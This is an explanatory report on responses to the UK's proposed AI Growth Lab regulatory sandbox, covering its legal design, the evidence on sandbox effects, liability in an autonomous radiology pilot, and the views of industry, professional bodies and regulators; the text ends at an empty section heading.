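# Responses to the UK's proposed AI Growth Lab

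## What the government proposed and where the plan stands

The AI Growth Lab is a proposed UK scheme that would let selected firms put AI products on the market while the government temporarily changed or suspended some legal requirements for them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed it on 21 October 2025 in a call for evidence, which is a request for views before a department settles a policy. In May 2026 the government made the Lab part of a promised law, the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let ministers run similar trials for other technologies. Trade associations, professional societies, academics, regulators, lawyers and parliamentarians have responded. They disagree about how much the Lab would help, which legal protections it could affect and how freely ministers should be able to change the law. As of early December 2026, the Lab was still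 a proposal, and Parliament had not passed an Act to establish it.

### What a regulatory sandbox is

The government's pamphlet for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), defines a regulatory sandbox as a supervised, time-limited environment where firms can test products with certain legal requirements "temporarily modified or disapplied". Disapplying a rule means exempting only the participants from it. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, opened a sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and other countries have since copied the model.

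Most UK sandboxes are only advisory, according to DSIT's call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab* (2025). The regulator helps a firm work out how existing rules apply to its product, without changing those rules. The medicines regulator's AI Airlock, for example, includes TORTUS, a tool that listens to conversations between clinicians and patients. Such tools face different requirements depending on whether they only take notes or also influence clinical decisions, and the regulator and developers are exploring how a firm can keep updating such a model without a slow approval process each time. The government's launch announcement, *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*, gives another example, a sandbox in which the Information Commissioner's Office helped the age-verification company Yoti refine its age-estimation technology.

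Radiology faces a legal barrier that a regulator's guidance cannot remove. Under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, registered healthcare professionals must fill three legally accountable roles whenever a patient has an X-ray or CT scan, and their duties include interpreting and reporting the result. Software can flag an abnormality or draft a report, but however accurate it becomes, it cannot replace the professional because it cannot be registered or bear legal responsibility. The Lab could suspend the requirement for registered professionals during a supervised trial, and DSIT named autonomous radiology as a possible subject.

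Its other examples were less far-reaching. In planning, AI might help with environmental impact assessments while a human still made the decision. Delivery robots might travel on pavements and roads, where some of the laws date from 1835. DSIT supported the general case for changing rules, rather than explaining them, with estimates of faster market entry, higher investment and greater economic output.

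### The legal route

DSIT sketched a route that begins with an Act of Parliament, also called primary legislation. The Act would give ministers a power to create sandboxes. It would also specify which regulations they could modify and which they never could. DSIT calls the untouchable group "red lines", and said it intended them to include:

- consumer protections
- safety provisions
- fundamental rights
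- workers' protections
- intellectual property rights

The questionnaire attached to the call has a slightly different list, which adds redress mechanisms and leaves out safety, but it presents the items as examples ("such as"). DSIT asked respondents what else belonged on the list, and they have argued about this at length. The Lab would apply across the UK in areas of regulation reserved to the Westminster Parliament. For devolved areas, DSIT said only that it looked forward to working with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

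Once the Act was in place, ministers would use powers under it to create each sandbox through secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend. Each sandbox would cover one kind of AI use. DSIT's examples were AI agents in professional services, AI for planning assessments and autonomous robots in advanced manufacturing. The secondary legislation would name the sectoral regulations that obstructed that use and modify them for a limited time.

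Firms would then apply to join. DSIT wanted applications from start-ups, large listed companies, global AI developers and innovators in the public sector. Each participant would receive a licence setting out the safeguards, monitoring and restrictions for its own product, and would run a supervised trial, or pilot. In the radiology case, the secondary legislation might lift the rule that a registered professional must report every scan, and a licence might confine one supplier to chest X-rays in a few hospitals. (Those conditions are invented for illustration. DSIT did not give a specimen licence.)

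During a pilot, the Lab would monitor the firm closely and could end it at any time. Regulators would enforce all unmodified rules as usual. Customers could still seek compensation under consumer law, contract law and tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

The last stage is permanent change. Without it, a firm whose pilot succeeded would face what DSIT calls a regulatory cliff-edge, because its product would become unlawful again when the trial ended. Its competitors would never have had the same freedom. The Lab could therefore recommend new guidance, a new code of practice or an amendment to the law. DSIT was also considering giving ministers a power to make tested changes permanent by secondary legislation, subject to "appropriate parliamentary scrutiny". If the tested rule was in an Act, ministers could then amend that Act without Parliament passing another one. Lawyers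 call this a Henry VIII power, and it is a large part of what the plan's critics object to.

The government's July 2026 pamphlet, *Regulatory sandboxes*, describes much the same route from a firm's side. Someone identifies a legal barrier, the government legislates for a sandbox, and businesses then apply. A firm whose new product faces a legal barrier could not apply until ministers had made a sandbox for that kind of product, though it could try to persuade them to make one.

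The pamphlet is vaguer than the call for evidence about permanent changes and safeguards. The government says it will be able to "lay legislation" to make changes permanent, but does not say what kind or how much Parliament would scrutinise it. It also promises to maintain "standards and protections" but does not repeat the list of red lines. Readers will probably have to wait for the text of the Bill to learn which protections cannot be changed.

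### Who would run the Lab

DSIT offered two illustrative models. In the first, central government would run a single Lab, which would be firms' single point of entry and would set up and supervise pilots in every sector. Sectoral regulators would sit on an oversight committee and help design and monitor the pilots. DSIT expected this model to suit products that many sectors could use. It also expected a central Lab to be better at anticipating new kinds of AI, because it could draw on the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

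In the second model, the government would appoint a lead regulator for each sandbox according to its existing remit. If a product crossed several remits, the relevant regulators would form a consortium led by one of them. DSIT thought this would work better in heavily regulated sectors, where a trial depends on specialist knowledge.

The government does not appear to have chosen between the two models. In the July pamphlet, it said the Lab would "bring multiple regulators together", which fits either one. It also hasn't settled who would oversee the operator. The questionnaire listed parliamentary scrutiny, a statutory committee of regulators and independent experts, and public reporting as options, and respondents could pick more than one.

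### From call for evidence to Bill

DSIT's original document gave 2 January 2026 as the closing date for responses, but its 18 December update gives 7 January. At the Lab's launch, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, presented it as a way to remove "needless red tape" without cutting corners. Ten days later, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan said in a parliamentary answer, republished as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that there would be clear red lines.

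The House of Lords discussed the legislation on 26 March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, called the Lab "an excellent intervention" and asked whether the government would introduce a single AI Bill for all sectors, since so many of its AI plans needed primary legislation. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, replied that the government preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use. She said officials were still considering the responses to the call, which would inform legislation that the government intended to introduce.

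That legislation turned out to cover more than AI. In her 2026 Mais Lecture, an annual address on economic policy, the then Chancellor announced plans to legislate for the Lab. On 13 May, the King's Speech, which lists the government's Bills for a parliamentary session, included the Regulating for Growth Bill. The official briefing notes, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), describe live-market trials in which "existing laws can be modified or suspended", in a passage that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes. The technologies being considered were medicines, autonomous ships, defence and AI.

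The Bill would also strengthen the growth duty, which legally requires regulators to have regard to economic growth. According to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech (Parliamentary programme) 2026* (2026), the government insisted that the Bill was "not about deregulation" and would not undermine consumer protections, workers' rights or regulators' operational independence. *King's Speech 2026* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that there was no separate AI Bill.

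The Lab was at first the whole proposal, but it became one use of a general power. In October 2025, DSIT asked near the end of its questionnaire whether the model might extend to other technologies. The government's pamphlet of 8 July 2026 listed the Lab as the third of three examples, after medicines and autonomous shipping.

On 7 September the new Chancellor, John Healey, promised that the sandbox powers would be "ready to deploy next year" (2027). HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) lists possible uses, including new medical treatments, delivery robots and autonomous vessels, but does not name the Lab. Ministers may still be just as interested in the Lab, since delivery robots were one of DSIT's original examples, but AI is clearly no longer the only selling point.

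### The position in December 2026

The government does not seem to have introduced the Bill. In September the Treasury described it as still to come, and Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026), published on 25 November, still calls it "proposed". The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries expects the parliamentary session to last until summer 2027, so Healey's date is feasible if ministers introduce the Bill soon. But his promise covers only the powers. Ministers would still have to make secondary legislation for a first sandbox and then select and license firms, so pilots could start well after the powers are in place.

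In the call, DSIT promised to summarise all the responses on GOV.UK and list the organisations that sent them, but the summary seems not to have appeared either. In May 2026 an MP or peer asked whether the department planned to publish a response. Narayan's answer of 5 June, available in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did not say whether it would or give a date. He wrote that the insights would inform further policy work and the choice of priority areas, and that the government would "set out further details shortly". The pamphlet published a month later explains the scheme to businesses but does not report what respondents told the government.

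It is unclear which department now owns the Lab. In July 2026 the government of the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and distributed its work. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. It assigns science and innovation to the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but does not mention the Lab.

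The business department is the most likely home for the Lab. The best evidence is the Treasury's September announcement, which describes the Bill as that department's, so the department is in charge of the powers the Lab depends on. But the Cabinet Office has the strategy and the institute whose expertise DSIT wanted a centrally run Lab to use. Narayan, still the AI minister, was to work across both departments, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026). It summarises a letter in which the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for urgent clarity about remits, budgets and ministerial portfolios.

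### Who has responded in public

Several organisations published their submissions to DSIT, or accounts of them. The industry group ACT | The App Association published *Written Evidence Submitted by ACT* (2026) on behalf of small technology companies in the UK, the EU and the United States. Among professional bodies, the Royal Statistical Society published *What the AI Growth Lab gets right*, and BCS, the chartered institute for IT, published *BCS' response to the AI Growth Lab consultation* (2026), which its policy manager, Penketh, compiled.

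Among researchers, Responsible AI UK (2026), a network of academics across the four nations, invited the leaders of all its funded projects to contribute and combined their replies. BILETA (2026), an association of academics who work on law and technology, sent a 13-page response. The Institute for the Future of Work, which published its views in *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025), has a direct interest because it runs its own sandbox project on AI in the workplace. One regulator, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, has his full answers public in *The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's response to the AI Growth Lab* (2026). His office has fewer than ten staff.

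Other public reactions are commentary and may not have been part of the evidence. The trade association techUK welcomed the plan on launch day in *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* (2025), and law firms wrote notes for clients, such as RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab* (2026).

The published submissions are only part of what DSIT received, so they cannot show the balance of opinion. Bodies with policy staff and members to inform tend to publish their responses, but a start-up that wants to enter the Lab with an unreleased product has good reason to keep its response private. Respondents could ask DSIT to treat their answers as confidential. DSIT also planned roundtables with innovators, regulators, businesses and the public, and the submissions do not include what people said there.

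Even the full set of answers would need careful reading, because the first substantive question had no negative option. It asked how far the Lab would make it easier to develop or adopt AI, and the options were "much easier", "somewhat easier", no effect and "don't know". Respondents who expected the Lab to make matters worse, for instance by damaging public trust, could say so only in the free-text answers, which DSIT limited to 300 words each.

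## Whether the Lab would speed up the use of AI

DSIT's economic case starts from low take-up of AI. In October 2025 it cited official statistics showing that only 21% of UK businesses used AI, and said that 60% of the businesses responding to an earlier government call for evidence saw regulation as a barrier to adoption. If the law is holding firms back, lifting it for selected products should bring more of those products to market. DSIT expected participants to attract 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox, and wrote that sandboxes "can accelerate time to market by 40%".

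The 21% and 60% figures are weaker support than they look. The first is more than a year old and doesn't show why the other 79% of businesses were not using AI. The second comes from the government's Technology Adoption Review, whose respondents chose to take part, and firms frustrated by regulation had more reason than most to respond. ITPro's *The tech industry reacts to the UK's AI Growth Lab* reports it as 60% of all businesses being reluctant to adopt AI because of policy and regulatory hurdles, which is a much stronger claim. A firm can also call regulation a barrier when other obstacles matter more.

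DSIT quoted an OECD estimate that AI could add £55 billion to £140 billion a year to UK output by 2030. That estimate covers AI across the whole economy, however it spreads. DSIT put the Lab's own contribution only at "billions of pounds" by 2035, based on an internal analysis of legal services and planning that it did not set out in the call.

### Where the investment and speed figures come from

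DSIT cites the OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) for both the 6.6-times and 40% figures. The OECD took them from academic articles, and both figures are about the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) sandbox for financial technology (fintech).

The OECD cites Goo and Heo (2020), *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry*, for the 6.6-times figure. Their own research compared fintech venture investment in nine countries before and after sandboxes were introduced, and did not follow individual participants. The figure appears in their review of previous work, where they write that firms' average investment rose 6.6 times after the firms left the UK sandbox, and cite another publication for this.

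The change in the multiple's meaning between sources matters more than the length of the citation trail. Goo and Heo describe firms raising more money after the sandbox than before it, whereas DSIT compares what participants would raise with what they would have raised "without sandboxing". Start-ups that survive tend to raise larger sums as they grow, so the before-and-after multiple could be large even if the sandbox had no effect.

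The 40% figure, which the OECD credits to a 2021 article by Truby and colleagues, comes from comparing the FCA's usual time for authorising a firm with the time for firms it supported. The OECD puts the number of supported firms at more than 700, but Goo and Heo report that the FCA had selected only 118 of 375 applicants for the sandbox. The larger number probably covers the FCA's whole Innovate programme, which also advises firms outside the sandbox. In one passage DSIT attributes the 40% to Innovate, "which includes a regulatory sandbox". Some of the time saved may therefore have come from ordinary advice.

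### What better studies of the FCA sandbox found

Two groups of researchers have since tested whether entering the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money, and neither found a gain close to 6.6-fold.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) compared firms that entered the sandbox at different times, which helps separate the effect of entry from general growth in fintech. They found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering and were 50% more likely to raise any. At that rate, a firm that would otherwise have raised £1 million would raise about £1.15 million on average, while DSIT's multiple implies at least £6.6 million. Participants were also more likely to survive and filed more patents.

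Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, addressed selection more directly. They paired each sandbox start-up with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. The sandbox firms were larger, averaging 22 employees compared with 11, and raised money in 17% of quarters compared with 13%. But they found no significant improvement after firms entered the sandbox. The average amount raised per quarter was about £402,000 before entry and £325,000 afterwards. They concluded that the sandbox did more to select strong companies than to speed up their progress.

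That study's fundraising comparison included only 38 sandbox firms, so it could easily have missed a 15% gain, though a 6.6-fold increase would have been much harder to miss. Selection probably explains much, and perhaps all, of the gap between participants and other firms. The most defensible available estimate of the effect of entry itself is 15%, and it comes from a single industry.

### Whether those results carry over

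DSIT presented the 40% figure as evidence for sandboxes that "make statutory modifications". RPC points out that regulators' own sandboxes often cannot override statute, so the FCA's scheme is a poor example. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons says the FCA is not providing "any regulatory exemptions" even in its newer AI sandbox, which it runs with Nvidia.

This difference could work in the Lab's favour. A fintech firm in the FCA's sandbox could usually have reached the market anyway, only later. An autonomous radiology system has no lawful route to market, so there is no standard approval time to cut by 40%. DSIT gives a similar example from finance, where independent financial advisers must be able to explain their recommendations and so cannot lawfully rely on a model too opaque to explain. The Lab could make such uses lawful, which guidance could not. But it would be slower to start than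 the FCA's sandbox, because ministers would have to legislate for each new sandbox, whereas the FCA could admit firms under powers it already had.

The sandbox's benefits to other firms are harder to carry over to the Lab. Hellmann and colleagues' most favourable finding was that more new companies appeared in the same industry within two or three quarters of a start-up entering the sandbox, and companies outside the sandbox raised more money about a year after its entry. One explanation they offer is imitation. The first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method.

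A Lab participant's rivals could not copy it in this way. They could learn from the pilot that a product worked, but could not sell their own version until the government changed the law for everyone. The Lab's effect on the 21% figure would therefore depend mostly on whether the law changed after the pilots. The OECD describes one project in the fifth group of firms in the FCA's sandbox that led to changes in money-laundering regulations, which let financial institutions use customers' electronic identities. But it found that after a sandbox, regulators more often issued guidance on existing law than amended it.

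### Industry support and its conditions

Technology businesses mostly welcomed the plan, with conditions about how the government would run it. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, began his endorsement with "If we get this right". He wanted the Lab to learn from existing sandboxes and work closely with AI businesses. techUK also asked its members how firms should move from the sandbox to selling at scale.

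The Startup Coalition, which lobbies for start-ups, responded to the Regulating for Growth Bill in May 2026. In *The King's Speech*, its executive director, Hallas, called the sandbox powers the Bill's most significant provision for the technology sector and said the group, which had campaigned for them, was "very pleased". He worried that the government might do too little. He wrote that the session's legislation should be judged on whether it produced radical change rather than "mere incremental improvements", and that trade-offs between growth and other aims could weaken it on its way through Parliament.

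The practitioners ITPro interviewed were more specific. Camden Woollven of the compliance group GRC International said pilots would produce evidence that regulators usually wait years for, so approvals would move faster and investors would "stop hesitating". Tom Lorimer, whose company Passion Labs has worked with a wealth-management firm inside the FCA's sandbox, wanted explicit timelines and transparent rules. He feared that without them the Lab could become "just another layer of administration dressed up as innovation". Jake Atkinson of the mortgage-technology firm MQube wanted participants to have the freedom to fail, but thought that freedom would become a liability without clear regulatory guidelines.

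These people work for firms that build AI products or advise on compliance, and some of them could gain directly from the Lab, so the conditions they attach to their support are more informative than their enthusiasm. Lorimer, who has first-hand experience of a sandbox, mainly asked for deadlines, which DSIT did not propose in its call for evidence.

### Whether the law is the main obstacle

The Royal Statistical Society agreed that the Lab would make it easier to develop and adopt AI, but said the Lab would not address the most significant barriers. It named skills gaps, data that is not ready for use and the difficulty of matching data to what AI can do. If ministers suspended a regulation, a hospital or a builder with incompatible records and no staff trained to use AI would still have those problems. The society also thought that a scheme covering the whole economy might lack focus and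 so be less relevant to its participants.

Regulation may still matter a lot to the firms that make AI products, even if most of their potential customers have other difficulties. But ACT | The App Association's *Written Evidence Submitted by ACT* casts doubt on whether those firms most need the Lab's power to suspend the law. ACT surveyed more than 500 small technology companies and reported that many had postponed launches, removed features or waited longer for access to advanced models because they were unsure how to comply. It blamed regulatory burdens, uncertainty and delay "rather than any single legislative provision". ACT still expected the Lab to make AI "somewhat easier" to develop or adopt. It thought the Lab would be most valuable for clarifying how existing laws apply and coordinating regulators' interpretations, neither of which requires a power to suspend the law, and for identifying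 where targeted reform would help.

Responsible AI UK, drawing on the OECD, says that regulation can make an innovation expensive, leave its legality uncertain or prohibit it. The network adds that firms sometimes think something is prohibited when it isn't. For example, truly anonymised data falls outside UK data protection law, but organisations often guard it as closely as personal data and refuse to share it. Guidance can correct that mistake, but a firm whose product really is illegal needs a change in the law. Nobody has published how many AI products are in that position. DSIT asked respondents to name specific legal barriers, so it may have some of the information needed to produce a count.

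Responsible AI UK's researchers held views on the overall effect ranging from no effect to "somewhat easier", and none gave the most favourable answer on DSIT's form. The network suggested that the name "Growth Lab" had confused some respondents, since the familiar term is "regulatory sandbox". It found the published evidence mixed, citing studies in which sandboxes attracted investment and others critical of their loose methods, early termination and poor evaluation. It also warned that a scheme involving several regulators could take longer to launch, because they would first have to agree on who could enter, what to test and how to monitor it.

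These doubts are about how much the Lab would achieve, and someone who wants faster adoption could share them all. Responsible AI UK also objects to part of the aim. It wants the government to focus on helping firms understand the rules "rather than suspending regulatory safeguards", and to open advice hubs and hotlines before the sandbox. It fears that the scheme could become disguised deregulation. But it does not oppose every suspension, and considers rules that require a person to perform a task good candidates for a trial where AI can do the task at least as well.

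When the Lab was launched, others also questioned whether it would speed up the use of AI. In City AM's *Can Britain's AI growth lab speed up innovation without risking safety?*, Bernhard Maier, a partner at the law firm Browne Jacobson, said sandboxing made perfect sense in some contexts but could be "inappropriate or dangerous" in others.

Safety could also affect how quickly AI spreads. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that AI would not spread through the economy if people did not trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. The committee was writing about AI safety in general, but its argument applies to the Lab. A pilot that harmed people could put customers off similar products, including ones that never needed an exemption.

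### Access for small firms

ACT's strongest warning was that small firms could struggle to get into the Lab. It said that regulatory flexibility should "reduce friction, not relocate it", and that sandboxes work badly when they create discretionary processes "that only well-resourced firms can navigate". It compared the risk to grant funding, where small companies are at a disadvantage if they cannot afford a specialist to write their applications. It asked for a clear scope, defined timelines, transparent decisions, and eligibility and reporting rules that take account of a firm's size. It also wanted participants to know what obligations they would face after a pilot. Atkinson told ITPro that the Lab would be anti-competitive if large incumbents dominated access.

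The government has so far answered that the Lab will be open to firms of every size, and DSIT asked for advice on application criteria and on protecting participants' patents. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later told a parliamentary committee that he and the Secretary of State had shifted towards "small tech rather than big tech", though he was describing AI policy generally.

This does not address ACT's concern. Even if a start-up and a global developer are both eligible, the start-up may not have lawyers to identify the obstructive regulation, propose safeguards and argue for an exemption. The Lab may make that imbalance worse than the FCA's sandbox did, because large companies are also better placed to persuade ministers to create a sandbox for their kind of product.

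The FCA's record offers mild reassurance that small firms can win places. The start-ups that Hellmann and colleagues studied had about twice as many employees as their matched rivals, but at 22 people they were still small. The study left out firms more than seven years old, so it cannot show how many places went to established companies. Cornelli and colleagues reported in VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* that smaller and younger firms gained the most funding from entering the sandbox. If the same holds for AI, an application process that favours large companies would give places to the firms that benefit least.

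## Which protections could be suspended, and who answers for harm

Most of the published responses accept that ministers should never be able to suspend certain laws, and several ask for a longer list than DSIT's. DSIT listed only broad headings, such as safety and workers' protections, without saying which Acts or regulations belonged under each. Many rules that keep AI products off the market also protect people, so a lot depends on which laws ministers put under each heading. For example, the radiology case that DSIT itself uses would need a change to a safety regulation.

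### What a radiology pilot would change

DSIT overstates the law when it says that registered professionals must fill all three accountable roles in radiology. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* require registration only for the referrer, who requests the scan, and the practitioner, who takes responsibility for justifying the radiation. The operator, who does the practical work, can be any adequately trained person the employer has entitled to do it. The operator's tasks include interpreting the image, which the regulations call clinical evaluation.

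Software cannot take the operator's place. Since October 2024 the regulations have treated it as equipment, and according to the official *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* it may support a clinical evaluation but "cannot be used autonomously". The guidance is not binding and only a court could settle the point, but a hospital that ignored the guidance would be taking a large risk.

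A pilot of autonomous reporting could therefore leave most of the system in place. Registered professionals would still request and justify each scan, and the hospital would keep its duties as employer, which it cannot delegate. Ministers would only have to lift the requirement for a trained person to interpret the image. That would be a smaller legal change than DSIT's description implies, but it would remove the person best placed to notice that the software is wrong.

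The radiology pilot is still hard to reconcile with a red line on safety. The minister made the 2017 regulations under a power to adopt "safety measures" on radiation, and the regulations partly implement a European directive on basic safety standards. The pilot is ruled out if the red line protects every safety regulation, but if it protects only the level of safety, ministers could replace the human reader with other safeguards as long as patients were no worse off.

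DSIT probably meant the second, since it wrote that pilots would identify rules that could change "without compromising protections". But someone would then have to judge before the pilot began that the software was safe enough to work alone, which is partly what the pilot is meant to find out.

The Royal College of Radiologists is more cautious than DSIT about the evidence for autonomous AI. Its *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), a general position paper on regulation rather than a response to the Lab, describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced". The college notes that large UK trials are exploring it, and wants regulators to demand more evidence as tools become more autonomous. DSIT thought it likely that some models would match or surpass human accuracy, and wanted to spare overstretched clinicians from double-checking them.

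The college's survey figures help explain the appeal of letting AI report on scans alone. In 2024, 69% of radiology departments used AI, but 56% said it had no effect on their workload and 37% said it increased it. Software cannot save much time if a person still has to read every scan. However, the college says introducing and monitoring AI tools is itself a lot of work, and a tool that reported on scans alone would presumably need more monitoring.

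### Earl Russell's question about safety

In the Lords exchange of 26 March 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell asked Baroness Lloyd to confirm that safety obligations would be among the red lines. He pointed out that the government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and was talking more about growth. Lloyd replied that the powers "would operate with robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety" (Hansard, 2026), almost word for word what DSIT had written in October.

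This did not answer his question, because a safeguard is a condition ministers attach when they change a rule, while a red line stops them from changing it. Lloyd could have said yes, because DSIT had already listed safety provisions among its intended red lines. She may just have been repeating agreed wording, but the radiology example gives the government a practical reason to avoid an unqualified yes.

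Russell also asked why, if safety was protected, the government was so reluctant to put safety duties in an AI Bill, and Lloyd did not address that either. When Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, raised the possible loss of control over superintelligent AI, Lloyd said this was separate from the Lab. That seems a fair but limited answer, since the Lab's purpose is to modify rules about particular uses of AI.

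### Who would answer for a missed diagnosis

DSIT promised that pilots would not affect people's rights to compensation. To test that promise, suppose that software in a pilot reports a chest X-ray as clear and no radiologist looks at it. A year later, doctors find an advanced tumour that was visible on the image. (The case is invented.)

If a radiologist had made the mistake, the patient could sue the NHS trust, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. The court would apply the Bolam test, which asks whether a responsible body of professional opinion would have supported what the radiologist did. The patient would also have to prove that the mistake had probably caused harm, for instance because earlier treatment would have worked better.

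*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is the best guide to who is liable when no radiologist is involved. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it in July 2026. The statement is not binding and covers AI generally, not the Lab.

The taskforce concluded that AI is not a legal person, so a hospital could not be liable for software's negligence in the way it is for an employee's. But hospitals have a non-delegable duty to treat their patients safely, which stays with the hospital whoever does the work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that a hospital would probably be liable under this duty for harm caused by AI, even if the hospital had not been negligent in allowing its use.

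The patient would probably still have someone to sue, though the claim might be harder to win. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that courts consider regulatory guidelines when deciding what reasonable care required. At present, a hospital that let software report scans alone would go against official guidance. In a pilot, it would have the government's permission, and its lawyers would cite that in its defence.

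It is also unclear what standard a court would apply to the software's reading of a scan. Competent radiologists sometimes miss tumours, and the hospital could argue that the software's error was no worse than theirs. Mishcon de Reya notes that it remains to be seen how the English courts will treat such claims.

The patient might instead bring a claim against the developer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 allows claims over defective products without proof of negligence, but Clyde & Co says pure software does not clearly meet the Act's definition of a product. Radiology equipment with built-in AI might count, while a chatbot might not. The Law Commission plans to review the definition, but any change could take time.

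A trust that paid compensation could try to recover the money from the developer, under an indemnity in their contract or through a statutory claim for a contribution. Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A pilot of an autonomous system might therefore shift some legal risk from clinicians to suppliers, and a start-up could find that risk hard to insure.

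The Royal College of Radiologists wants a national deliberation on who should be liable when clinicians use AI and when tools are fully autonomous. The models it mentions include joint liability between the manufacturer and either the trust or the government, and sole liability for the manufacturer when a tool works alone. DSIT did not propose how to divide liability in the Lab or say whether participants would need insurance.

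Radiology is a relatively easy case for compensation because the patient can claim against an NHS trust. Someone who took bad advice from a start-up's AI financial adviser might keep every legal right but recover nothing if the company had no money. DSIT could deal with this by making insurance a condition of each licence.

Compensation is also only one kind of accountability. The General Medical Council can investigate a radiologist who makes a serious mistake and, in the worst cases, stop them from practising, but it could not do that to software. The Professional Standards Authority (2026), which oversees the ten regulators of health professionals, told DSIT that requirements for clear accountability and liability "must remain in place" during pilots. It argued that uncertainty about them already undermines confidence in AI.

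A licence might partly satisfy the authority by naming a radiologist responsible for the system's overall performance. That radiologist would answer for how well the hospital had tested and monitored the software, but nobody would be professionally responsible for the reading of a particular patient's scan.

### Whether healthcare should be in the Lab at all

The strongest opposition among the published responses comes from the Royal College of Nursing, a union and professional body with more than half a million members. It asked DSIT "in the strongest possible terms" to take healthcare out of the Lab, and said it was generally opposed to the model in every sector. It thinks no health regulation should be eligible for suspension. Where hospitals test AI under existing rules, it wants registered professionals to remain responsible for decisions and says AI must not operate autonomously, a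 condition that would rule out DSIT's radiology pilot.

The college is worried about its members as well as patients. It fears that a nurse who followed an AI tool's mistaken output could face career-ending consequences if the pilot had suspended the professional rules that normally apply. The college warned of a possible industrial dispute if employers asked nurses to work outside those rules. It also said that everyone involved in a pilot should give informed consent, which DSIT did not mention in its call.

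Its description of the Lab as a "largely unregulated pilot scheme" goes too far, because regulators would still enforce every rule that ministers had not modified. Its better argument is that the government can already amend health regulations, after proper consultation, when a useful AI tool needs it. For example, the government reviewed the radiation regulations in 2022 and 2023, and the resulting amendments, including the one on software, took effect in October 2024.

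A year or two does not seem very long to decide whether a machine should read scans unsupervised, though DSIT could use the same history to argue that the normal process is slow and has allowed only software that assists a person.

The Professional Standards Authority viewed the Lab more favourably than the nurses did. It expected the Lab to make AI "somewhat easier" to develop or adopt, and saw value in getting health regulators to work together. But it would not let the Lab change any rule that protects patient safety, public confidence or professional accountability, a limit that, read strictly, would leave little for a clinical pilot to change.

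Health regulators may also get a separate route for trying out new tools. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published advice to the government, though not in response to the Lab. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission recommended staged authorisation, which would let well-prepared hospitals use a product under extra controls while its maker gathered evidence for full approval. The commission also recommended wider use of sandboxes.

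Approving a product would not by itself make autonomous radiology lawful, because separate radiation regulations require a human operator. Patients may not want that requirement removed. Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, said patients had told the commission they wanted AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians", according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*.

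### Consumers, privacy and policing

The consumer organisation Which? (2025) welcomed the red lines on human rights, consumer rights and redress. It asked DSIT to add data protection, privacy and protections against discrimination. Responsible AI UK's list is longer and includes environmental standards.

Which? supports a Lab that covers the whole economy, because AI products often combine data from different sectors. But it thinks this could make complaints harder. Redress schemes and regulators' definitions of a vulnerable consumer differ between sectors. If an AI assistant switched someone's energy supplier and arranged a loan for a new boiler, for example, the customer might not know which scheme should handle a complaint. A red line would preserve the rights under both schemes, but it wouldn't make clear which one to use.

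Which? also wants the Lab to look for gaps where consumers need new protections, not only for rules to remove. It asks for monitoring of lost time, financial loss, and psychological and physical harm, including whether some groups suffer more than others. It accepts that regulators might give participating firms some assurance about enforcement, provided the firms' liability to other people stays the same.

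William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, disagrees with Which? about data protection. He called human rights "sacrosanct" in policing, but named data protection as an area where the Lab could be flexible. This distinction is hard to apply to live facial recognition, the technology he most wants the Lab to test. Data protection law limits how the police can collect and keep images of people's faces, so relaxing it could weaken the privacy rights he wants to preserve.

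Webster's main complaint is that policing has too little specific law on these technologies, and the power to suspend rules does little to fill that gap. He suggested police could use the Lab to test facial recognition while the government developed a legal framework, on which it was consulting separately. He also warned that police trials might "conflict directly with Human Rights legislation". If human rights are a red line, the Lab could not make such a trial lawful.

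### Workers, intellectual property and corporate liability

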